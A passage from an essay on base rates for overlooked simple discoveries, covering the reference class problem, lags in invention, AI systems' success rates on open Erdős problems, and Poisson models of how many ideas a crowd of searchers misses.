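Even with a perfect count, we would still have to choose which inventions to compare with a change in neural network architecture. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A forty-year-old smoker who runs marathons has a different chance of dying within ten years depending on whether we class him as a forty-year-old, a smoker or a runner. Using the narrowest class doesn't help, because it contains only him. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. In his view, probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so we should always say what they are conditional on.

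*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for somebody who predicts many individual cases at once, but can't solve it for one case alone. Whether architecture research has missed something large is a single case, so by this argument the tools can't solve the problem there.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the choice can matter.

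| Reference class | Inventions | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inventions | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Well-funded fields since 1900 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Problems with cheap tests | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Well-funded since 1900, with cheap tests | 30 | 1 | 3% |

Architecture research fits all four classes, at least for changes that show their value in small networks. So someone who thinks the field has missed nothing can quote 2%, and an opponent can quote 10%, with both figures calculated correctly. The last class is the most similar to architecture research, but it has only one late invention. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

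Real data might put the classes in a different order. Money and modern communication should make late discoveries rarer in fields since 1900, but long lags in those fields have had less time to end. Quick, easy tests should also help searchers, but filling that class with famous mathematical problems will produce a high share of late answers, because a problem becomes famous by staying unsolved.

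The economist Robin Hanson recommends forecasting technology's future from similar past cases instead of imagining a sequence of events. *Inside Outside View* recounts Yudkowsky's reply that this ends in "reference class tennis", where each side argues from a different set of past cases. The same article describes an experiment in which relying on past cases would have worked well. Students who pictured their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. But iron furnaces are a less reliable guide to neural networks than one year's shopping is to the next, because furnaces and networks have little in common.

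The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested using more than one reference class, in a conversation quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). If the classes agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they don't, it needs more thought. *The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 essay, argues that this further thought should produce a model of why the cases differ. For instance, schools that the government judges by test scores find ways to raise the scores without teaching better. Once we understand the incentive, we can say where the same thing will and won't happen without arguing about which institutions resemble schools.

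For late inventions, the model would relate the lag to factors such as the number of searchers, the variety of approaches they try and the cost of a test. We could then enter the values for architecture research without deciding whether it is more like ironmaking or coding theory. Building the model would take far more cases than the dozen or so that people usually discuss, because a model with several variables can fit a dozen cases by chance.

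### Searches with nothing large to find

Researchers in some fields searched hard for a large, simple improvement and found none because none existed. Sorting a list by comparing two items at a time is a clear example. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Three items have six possible orders, so two comparisons, which can distinguish only four, are not always enough. The same calculation for 1,000 items gives a minimum of 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 8,977, so no method of this kind can reduce that number by more than about 5%.

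The limit applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program that sorts numbers by their digits can avoid it, so somebody may still get around a proven limit by changing the problem.

In an older example from algebra, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations of the third and fourth degree by 1545, and for more than 250 years some of the best of them looked for one for the fifth degree. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists that uses only arithmetic and roots. An essayist in 1800 could easily have described such a formula as a simple discovery that everybody had missed. More recently, error-correcting codes for ordinary noise have come very close to Shannon's limit, which leaves little room for improvement.

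A conjectured limit is much weaker evidence than a proof, as Kolmogorov and Yao both discovered.

These cases affect two different rates. Suppose we examine ten crowded fields. Four had nothing large and simple left to find, five found their improvement promptly, and one found it decades late. Then one in six of the improvements that existed came late, and one in ten of the fields had overlooked something for decades. The first rate measures how good crowds are at searching, so the four empty fields are irrelevant to it. The second is closer to what we want to know about architecture research, because nobody knows whether a large simple improvement to the transformer exists. Lists of late inventions leave out the empty fields.

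### A procedure for counting

A researcher who wants a base rate can avoid most of these errors by working in this order:

1. Write down the inclusion rules before looking at any cases. They should define "simple", "useful" and "crowded field", and say how many years count as late. Crawford considers a decade or more from a key technology to a commercial product normal, and two or three decades from a scientific discovery, so a threshold of ten years would catch many ordinary cases.
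2. Draw cases at random from a list that somebody made for another purpose.
3. Judge whether each invention was feasible, useful, simple and sought without knowing when it appeared, as far as possible. Use two judges and report how often they disagree.
4. Keep every case that meets the rules, including prompt inventions, uncertain ones and searches that ended in a proof that there was nothing to find.
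5. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable rules and publish all the results.

For the second step, Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies, each linked to the earlier ones it depends on. These links would help estimate when each technology first became feasible. If a random sample of 150 included no late inventions, the true rate would probably be below 2%. But perhaps only 30 of the 150 would be simple devices from fields with many searchers, and if none of those were late, the rate for such devices could still be almost 10%. The database also contains only technologies that were invented, so the researcher would need a separate list of failed searches, for example from old prize competitions.

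Patent law has a test for whether people were searching for an invention. According to BlueIron IP's *§716.04 Long-Felt Need and Failure of Others*, a guide to the American examiners' manual, an applicant who claims a long-felt need must show with objective evidence that people in the field recognized the problem and that it went unsolved for a long time. Failed patents, prizes and complaints in trade journals from before the invention would count, but an assumption that weavers would have wanted it would not.

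Blind judging is the hardest step, because most educated people know roughly when the bicycle appeared. Obscure inventions work better, as do descriptions with the names and dates removed. Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to judge a large number of inventions, but today's models were trained on accounts of how each one turned out. Telling a model to forget doesn't work. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models recalled past economic figures accurately even when told to use only what people knew at the time. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a useful check from finance, which gives a model only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date. If the model still answers, it must be relying on memory. A researcher could give a model only the problem an invention solved and see whether it names the inventor.

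It would be better to use a model whose training data doesn't mention the invention. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text from before 1931 and propose testing whether it can arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier. The model could also be used to judge whether those inventions looked feasible in 1930. But some later text slipped into its training data, so it has learned about the United Nations, and it is much weaker than current models. Given examples of computer programs, it could write only very simple ones. It would be no use for the hot blast or the flying shuttle, because its training data covers them.

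The last step matters because several of the rules could reasonably be set in more than one way. Suppose 60 inventions qualify and six of them appeared more than twenty years after they became feasible, which makes 10% late. With a threshold of fifty years, only two might be late, or 3%. If another six have uncertain feasible dates and we count them all as late at the twenty-year threshold, the figure is 20%. Readers who see only the 10% can't tell that these choices can change the result sixfold.

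## Counts of late inventions and of easily solved open problems

Nobody seems to have run a count that follows all the rules for a fair one, but three counts are still more informative than lists of striking cases because they also include ordinary cases. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, estimated lags for most of 190 major inventions. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. Several teams have also run AI systems over whole lists of unsolved mathematical problems to see how many a new kind of searcher could solve.

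### Potter's lags for 166 inventions

In a study published in May 2026, Potter used Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, to estimate when each invention first became feasible. The estimates were based on a hypothetical team that spends five years in a workshop trying to build the invention with what people knew and had at a given date. The "plausible" date is the earliest at which such a team might have succeeded, and the later "straightforward" date is the earliest at which it should have succeeded without great difficulty. If a device appeared in 1850, a plausible date of 1780 would give a lag of 70 years, and a straightforward date of 1830 would give a lag of 20.

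The model dated 166 of the 190 inventions. Some of the numbers below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Lag | Inventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 years from the plausible date | About 60 of 166 | 36% |
| Over 100 years from the plausible date | 30 of 166 | 18% |
| Over 50 years from the straightforward date | About 17 of 166 | 10% |
| The same, for inventions after 1900 | 0 of 60 | 0% |

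Either a tenth or a third of these inventions came more than fifty years late, depending on how easy we think the team's job should have been. This choice of definition affects the result more than adding another hundred inventions would.

The change around 1900 is too big to be luck. About 17 of the 106 inventions from before 1900 (16%) had a long straightforward lag, and none of the 60 later ones did. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of finding none in 60 would have been about 1 in 36,000.

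But Potter's result of none in 60 excludes only rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. If 5% of modern inventions came that late, a random sample of 60 would still include none of them 4.6% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046.

His list also stops in 1970. Any invention on it that became straightforward after 1920 must therefore have a lag under fifty years, so the result was certain in advance for those inventions. The result is informative for older ideas, because a device that became straightforward in 1860 and took sixty years to invent would have appeared in 1920, and the list has no such device.

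Potter's threshold of fifty years is also very generous. Turbo codes came about ten years late, and Plath's handle came seventeen years after Sadow's strap, yet both would count as prompt. A fifteen-year delay in finding an improvement to neural networks would be a serious oversight, and a count of fifty-year lags can't show whether such delays are rare.

The method probably makes some lags look longer than they were, because it counts an invention as feasible once the team could have built a working model, even if nobody had a use for it. A workshop could probably have built something like Drais's two-wheeler well before 1817, but most riders who tried the real one soon gave it up.

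The dates are also an AI model's estimates, and its training data covered how all of these inventions turned out. Hindsight could make its feasible dates too early, but the estimates could also be pulled towards the year a device really appeared. Asking the model again would show whether its answers are consistent, but not whether they are right, because an error from the training data would probably recur. Comparing its dates with those that historians have worked out part by part, as they have for the bicycle's tyres and chain, would be a better test.

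The biggest problem for our purposes is that major inventions needn't be simple, and some had few searchers. Suppose only 15 of the 60 modern inventions were simple devices from crowded fields. Even if none of those 15 came late, the true rate of late invention could still be as high as 18%. The list also excludes inventions that people are still overlooking.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

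A trend should jump when someone finds a large improvement that everyone had overlooked, so the frequency of jumps is indirect evidence about how often many searchers miss such improvements.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the new record came 95 years early. The group recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

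Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. The researchers had looked for trends that jumped, starting from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The group therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

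*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind all the large, robust jumps, so we can roughly count how many jumps came from a simple idea. AI Impacts didn't make this count, and Grace leaves open whether jumps come from insights more than from steady work on known methods.

| Event | What jumped | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | A much bigger stone building project than any before |
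| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | A technology already in use on land |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Persistence after several failures |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | A wish to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
| Non-stop flight across the Atlantic, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aircraft with enough range |
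| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | A new theory of bridge design |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | New physics and about $23 billion in 2018 money |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | Rockets with enough range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | An unexpected kind of material |

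Most of these have little to do with overlooked ideas. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. When one finally could, those years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the Atlantic crossing record all at once. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years, so other shipbuilders hadn't missed much.

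The bridge may be an exception. It was unusually thin for its length and lacked the trusses that normally stiffened long suspension bridges. Leaving them out was a very simple change, although the designers needed the new theory to know that it was safe.

Superconductors are a better example, and perhaps the best in the survey. They carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The first, found in 1911, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and physicists raised that temperature slowly over the following decades. They took a 1957 theory to mean that nothing could superconduct above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic containing oxygen reached roughly that limit, which surprised people because the known superconductors of interest were alloys. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

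Making the 1987 material takes little more than grinding a few powders together and baking them. The formula fits on one line, and a laboratory can check it quickly. Many researchers wanted superconductors that worked at higher temperatures, but a theory had led them not to expect one in certain kinds of material, much as experience had led ironmasters to keep their air cold. The material may still have been hard to find, because chemists can mix and bake a huge number of compounds.

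So one or two of the ten events came from something like a simple idea, which means 3% to 5% of the 38 trends had such an event. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, since another reader could sort the ten events differently.

Famous stories were a poor guide to which trends jumped. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a fairly simple machine for removing seeds from cotton, put the amount a worker could clean only 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have brought much larger jumps, but the records are so thin that the researchers may be missing the steps in between. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because those deaths were already falling.

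The survey also gives some support to Christiano's view that competition smooths progress. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well it does its main job. Eleven of the 16 trends in product features had a large jump, but none of the six trends in product performance did. Shipbuilders don't usually try to make the world's biggest ship, whereas cotton gin builders do try to clean more cotton. But with only six performance trends, the true share with a large jump could be as high as 39%, and Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions for later work.

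This survey would also have missed the gains that matter most here. If the efficiency of neural networks doubles every year, a change with a compute multiplier of 3 is worth about 1.6 years of progress (2^1.6 ≈ 3), and AI Impacts wouldn't record it. A ten-year jump would need a multiplier of 1,024. The survey's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no ten-year jump. Even AlexNet, the 2012 network that convinced many researchers to work on neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. So AI could have had many late discoveries worth a factor of 3 without any ten-year jumps.

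### AI systems on whole lists of problems

Unsolved problems in mathematics allow a more direct count, because a team can fix a list in advance, give every problem to the same AI system, and report all the results. Until recently, hardly anyone did this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes a warning from a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's Noam Brown did not say how many failures accompanied the ten solutions of August 2026, though Zvi quotes him as saying the company hadn't spent much on each problem.

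Tony Feng and colleagues ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures that the website of Erdős's problems still marked as open. It found answers to 13 of them, or 1.9%. Eight of those answers were already in the literature, so only five, or 0.7% of the 700, were new.

Those eight are failures of communication rather than search, like those in the history of the fast Fourier transform, even though people in the subject care a great deal about who proved what.

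In another trial, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on 353 statements about Erdős problems. Volunteers had already translated the statements into Lean, so a computer could check any proof. The system settled nine statements, or 2.5%. A statement isn't always a whole problem, and these nine belonged to seven problems, four of which the system completely and unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, it proved only a variant of one and settled two of the three parts of another.

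The remaining problem shows why a person still needs to read a checked proof. It asks about the "density" of a set, a term with several technical meanings. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under a second, and the claim is still open under a third. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a computer can confirm a proof of a formal statement without confirming that the statement is what the mathematician meant, or that the result is new.

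### The 68 hard problems

Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom runs the Erdős Problems website. By August 2026 the site had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he found especially interesting and difficult. He included a conjecture only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Most of the 68 had received a lot of attention over the past few decades.

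Five AI models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers. An answer counted only if it was a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, or 3% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

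When the researchers ran Astra again, it solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. So although a lead of two problems would normally mean very little, the other models may well have failed on both because they were weaker rather than by chance.

The conjecture that Astra solved six times out of six, number 74, concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. A graph is bipartite if we can paint its dots in two colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs that are almost bipartite, meaning that we can make any n dots bipartite by deleting a few lines, and the number of deletions grows extremely slowly with n. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth.

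Astra proved that if the growth is slow enough, three colours always suffice. Roughly, the proof deletes a few lines at a time until the graph is bipartite, paints it with two colours, and then puts the lines back in stages, using a third colour to repair the clashes. Bloom calls the argument elementary. The six disproofs seemed, at first look, to contain three different arguments. Finding an answer cost between $47 and $271 each time. This comes close to an overlooked simple answer, although the AI needed hours to find it.

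Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős dated to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. In the set of the first n powers of two, the largest member is half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction had reduced this to 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős thought the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as we like if n is large enough. Two of its four attempts succeeded, at costs of $405 and $1,384, both above the benchmark's limit.

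With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures in total. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Most of the remaining conjectures got two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and none of those succeeded. At that point, the results suggested that only a handful of the conjectures were within reach.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

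### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on hundreds of open problems, and this time it disclosed how many the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the total at 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 by the time Leech and colleagues wrote.

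| Trial | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, conjectures marked open | 700 | 13, of which 5 new | 1.9%, or 0.7% new |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, formal statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hard Erdős conjectures, official run | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same list, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone, the same list, by 29 October 2026 | 68 | 17 | 25% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, open problems | About 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9%, or 6% in full |

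The share solved, in the last column, depends on how strong the searchers were as well as how easy the answers were, so it can't be read as the share of open problems with an easy answer that everybody had missed. The rows for the 68 hard conjectures show this. The list stayed the same, but the share solved went from 0% for four models to 25% for everybody within about two months because more and stronger searchers worked on the conjectures.

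Many of the answers aren't simple. One of OpenAI's papers is a 199-page proof about the zeta function, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Another takes 62 pages to show that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other new results from the same release. But a long proof can come from a modest idea. The zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which can be stated in a line.

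OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about three hours of the thinking that ChatGPT Pro customers can buy. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. Once this model existed, then, it could find a typical answer cheaply, which is some evidence that such answers were easy to find. It isn't evidence that people could have found them as easily, because the model can draw on far more of the literature than any one mathematician knows.

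Results from one release also depend on each other. Four other papers cite the zeta result. Bloom's list has seven conjectures about the same kind of set, so one new insight might in principle settle several of them. Bloom thinks this would be surprising, but if it happened, we'd be wrong to count them as separate oversights.

### Easy answers that the systems missed

The trials could also understate how many easy answers exist, because an AI system can fail to find one, or find one and fail to write it in Lean. For example, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls the conjecture simple to explain and mathematically deep. The proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a known theorem that Lean's library lacked. Such a proof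 would probably have counted as a failure under a $300 limit.

Another project, First Proof, gives a rough idea of how often AI systems find a short proof when one exists. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had already solved with short, unpublished proofs. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on these problems, and expert referees accepted at least one solution for seven of the ten.

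If a system finds 70% of the short answers on a list and solves 2% of the list that way, then about 3% of the problems had short answers. But the 70% comes from only ten problems. The true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%, which would put the share of problems with short answers between about 2% and 6%. First Proof's problems may also have been too easy for current systems, as Adamczewski and Bloom suggest. An open problem whose short answer nobody has found is probably harder than one whose author solved it in the normal course of work.

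### How much people had already tried

Bloom used to criticize people for treating his website as a test of AI, pointing out that the problems vary enormously in how much work they have received. Many of those that AI solved were obscure and forgotten until the website made them popular. Their solutions were often straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Such a solution shows that nobody had looked, which isn't surprising when Erdős left more than a thousand questions.

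A problem should be less likely to have an easy answer if many people have already tried to solve it. Suppose that 10% of new problems have an easy answer, and that a serious attempt finds an easy answer half the time when there is one. About 5% of problems still unsolved after one attempt would then have an easy answer, but only about 0.3% of those still unsolved after five. If a list mixes neglected problems with famous ones, the share with easy answers depends mostly on the proportion of each.

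The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all five people began with the same wrong step, as people did on Erdős problem 1196, we would learn much less from the later attempts than from the first.

AI systems have also been screening the list. Bloom chose his 68 from problems still open in August 2026, after people had been giving Erdős problems to chatbots for a year or more. He estimated that AI had already solved three to five of similar quality. Including those, 20 to 22 out of 71 to 73 problems had been solved by the end of October, or nearly 30%.

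OpenAI's results suggest that AI does better on famous problems than on neglected ones, the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. According to Leech and colleagues, the release includes results on 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Even if OpenAI's model attempted all 500, it made progress on 18% of them. The other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most 8%.

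This may be because OpenAI spent more computing on famous problems (the zeta result didn't come from its standard procedure) or left minor results out of the release. But attention could also have two opposite effects. Each failed attempt makes it less likely that a problem has an easy answer, while each published partial result gives the next searcher more to work with. After fifty years of work, a famous problem may have many partial results that nobody has combined.

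## Models of what a crowd of searchers misses

Counts of inventions and solved problems leave out whatever nobody has found yet. Since the 1960s, researchers who study science have tried to estimate how much is missing by looking at how often several people make the same discovery. The more often this happens, the less there probably is left to find.

### Discoveries that several people made

Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if two or more people made it independently, and a singleton if only one person did. Calculus, the telephone and the fast Fourier transform are all multiples. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

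The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that this idea was itself a multiple, since scholars had been rediscovering it for centuries. In 1961 he had made the stronger claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

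Cavendish's case is useful because his secrecy let others keep searching, whereas publication usually ends the search, as it did for Karatsuba's method. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) objects that Merton's kind of reasoning begs the question, and I think that's fair. Calling a singleton a multiple that publication cut short assumes that others would have made the same discovery.

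Merton was describing discoveries that somebody made. Even if he was right that someone else would otherwise have made each of them, many other ideas could have gone undiscovered.

### The Poisson model

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, gave a simple model of what a crowd of searchers misses in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). A thousand blindfolded men each reach up at random for one of a thousand apples. Some apples get one hand and some get several, but about 368 get none.

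Suppose that searchers find each idea μ times on average, independently and at random. The chance that they find a particular idea exactly n times is then μⁿe^(−μ)/n!, the Poisson distribution. For n = 0 this is e^(−μ), the share of ideas that nobody finds. The table applies this formula to 1,000 ideas.

| Times found | μ = 1 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 368 | 50 |
| Once | 368 | 149 |
| Twice | 184 | 224 |
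| Three times | 61 | 224 |
| Four times or more | 19 | 353 |

Tripling the number of searchers therefore cuts the share of ideas missed from 37% to 5%. But the μ = 1 column weakens Ogburn and Thomas's conclusion. Searchers find 632 ideas there, and 264 of those (42%) are multiples. A historian could compile a long list of these multiples and conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though the searchers missed more than a third of the ideas they could have found.

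We can't count the missed ideas, but if the model is right we can estimate their number from the ideas that were found. The number of ideas found twice divided by the number found once is μ/2, so doubling that ratio gives μ. This gives μ = 2 × 184/368 = 1 in the first column and μ = 2 × 224/149 ≈ 3 in the second.

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's contain no singletons, so we have to compare triples with doubles. The ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3. Merton's list has 51 triples and 179 doubles, which gives a μ of 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85.

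| List | Total | Found twice | Three times | Four times | Estimate of μ | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogburn and Thomas, 1922 | 148 | 90 | 36 | 9 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Merton, 1961 | 264 | 179 | 51 | 17 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Simonton, 1979 | 579 | 449 | 104 | 18 | 0.69 | 50% |

These rough estimates use only two numbers from each list, and the lists probably share many famous cases. But the estimates agree fairly well with the published analysis. In *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarizes his own papers, the psychologist Dean Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in the first two lists. He later put the chance that nobody makes a given discovery at over one third, which corresponds to a μ below 1.1. He called the undiscovered ideas "nulltons".

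Simonton also suspected that historians overlook many multiples, especially those with few discoverers, which would make the true share of nulltons higher. If Merton's list lacked 100 doubles, for instance, the estimate of μ would fall to 0.55 and the share of nulltons would rise to 58%.

Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) uses a better list because it includes singletons. The list has the same 190 major inventions as his study of lags. He found other plausibly independent efforts for 105 of them, counting detailed descriptions and serious attempts that failed. In 72 cases, more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

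In the Poisson model, the share of discovered ideas that are multiples is 1 − μ/(e^μ − 1). Potter's 72 out of 190 is 38%, which gives a μ of about 0.9 and a missed share of 41%. Using all 105 instead of 72 gives a μ of about 1.4 and a missed share of 24%. So two quite different ways of counting suggest that searchers miss roughly a quarter to a half of the ideas within their reach.

Potter's rates of multiple invention are well below those usually claimed. Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them. If 95% of inventions were multiples, μ would be about 4.5 and searchers would miss only 1%. Potter's figures are the better basis for an estimate because he took his inventions from a general timeline instead of a list of multiples.

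### What the counts of multiples can't tell us

The same arithmetic gives an absurd answer for ordinary research papers. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a study of structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. They submit each finished model to a shared database, usually in confidence until they publish, so the record shows when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. They were on average perhaps halfway through, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project.

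The database measures how often two projects overlap. It is weak evidence of how many people would have solved a protein eventually, because the second team had only a short time to finish before the first team's paper appeared. If we put 2.9% into the Poisson formula anyway, μ is about 0.06 and biologists would miss 94% of the proteins they could work out.

Clancy handles this by treating the figure as a yearly rate. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes an idea, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 67% to 54% (0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰). At 10% a year, it would be 12%. He thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas that everyone can see are important, but that most other ideas would go decades without anyone else discovering them.

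It can also be hard to decide whether two people made the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz, for example, approached the calculus differently. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes harder cases, in which people saw something and ignored it. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after noticing the bones of his hand on a photographic plate. Two men in Pennsylvania had made similar pictures years before and filed them away. William Crookes, whose tubes produced the rays, had noticed that photographic plates fogged near the tubes, but he returned the equipment as defective.

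Whether X-rays count as found once or several times depends on which failure we want to measure. Several people came across the effect, so a second encounter was likely. Only Röntgen looked into it, so μ for recognizing its value was much lower. A researcher who tries a good change to a neural network, gets a slightly odd result and moves on is like Crookes, who came across the effect but didn't look into it.

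The social scientists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner criticized the Poisson model in 1983 for ignoring communication. News of a discovery should make others less likely to repeat it, so discoveries of the same idea aren't independent events. Simonton replied that the lists show the opposite, with further discoveries slightly more likely after the first.

He then ran six computer simulations that added features such as communication of successes, communication of failures, and differences in the chance of success. All six produced the same pattern of doubles, triples and so on, but they gave different numbers of nulltons. This is a serious problem for estimates like those above, because a model can fit every multiple on the list and still be badly wrong about how many discoveries nobody made.

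### Ideas that differ in how easy they are to find

Price's men reach at random, so every apple has the same chance of being picked. In real research, some ideas are easier to find than others. We can allow for this by giving each idea its own average number of finders and letting those averages follow a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on a parameter k. The number of times people find an idea then follows the negative binomial distribution. When k is small, most ideas have low averages and a few have very high ones. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) treats the same kind of problem for repeated accidents and attacks of disease.

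The share of ideas that nobody finds is now (1 + μ/k)^(−k). With μ = 3 and k = 0.5, this is 7^(−0.5), or 38%, compared with 5% in the Poisson model. The expected number of finders still averages three across all ideas, but it is above eight for each of the easiest tenth and below 0.05 for each of the hardest tenth.

Adding searchers also helps much less:

| Average number of finders, μ | Missed if all ideas are equally easy | Missed if k = 0.5 |
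|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 38% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 30 | Practically none | 13% |

With k = 0.5, μ would have to be about 200 to bring the missed share down to 5%. That would take roughly 66 times as many searchers as in the row for μ = 3, because most of the newcomers would rediscover the easy ideas.

We can use the lists to check whether some ideas are easier to find than others. If all ideas were equally easy, comparing triples with doubles would give the same μ as comparing quadruples with triples. If ideas differ, the estimate rises at each step, because the ideas that three people found are easier on average than those that two people found. In Merton's list, the estimate rises from 0.85 to 1.3 (4 × 17/51) and then to 1.8 over three successive comparisons. Simonton's list of 579 gives 0.69 twice in a row, as the Poisson model predicts, and Ogburn and Thomas's estimate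 falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The lists contain few quadruples, so none of this is conclusive.

Simonton's small effect in the "wrong" direction also fits here. If each discovery makes the next one more likely, the result is again a negative binomial distribution. The lists therefore can't be used to distinguish that explanation from the more natural one, that some ideas are easier than others.

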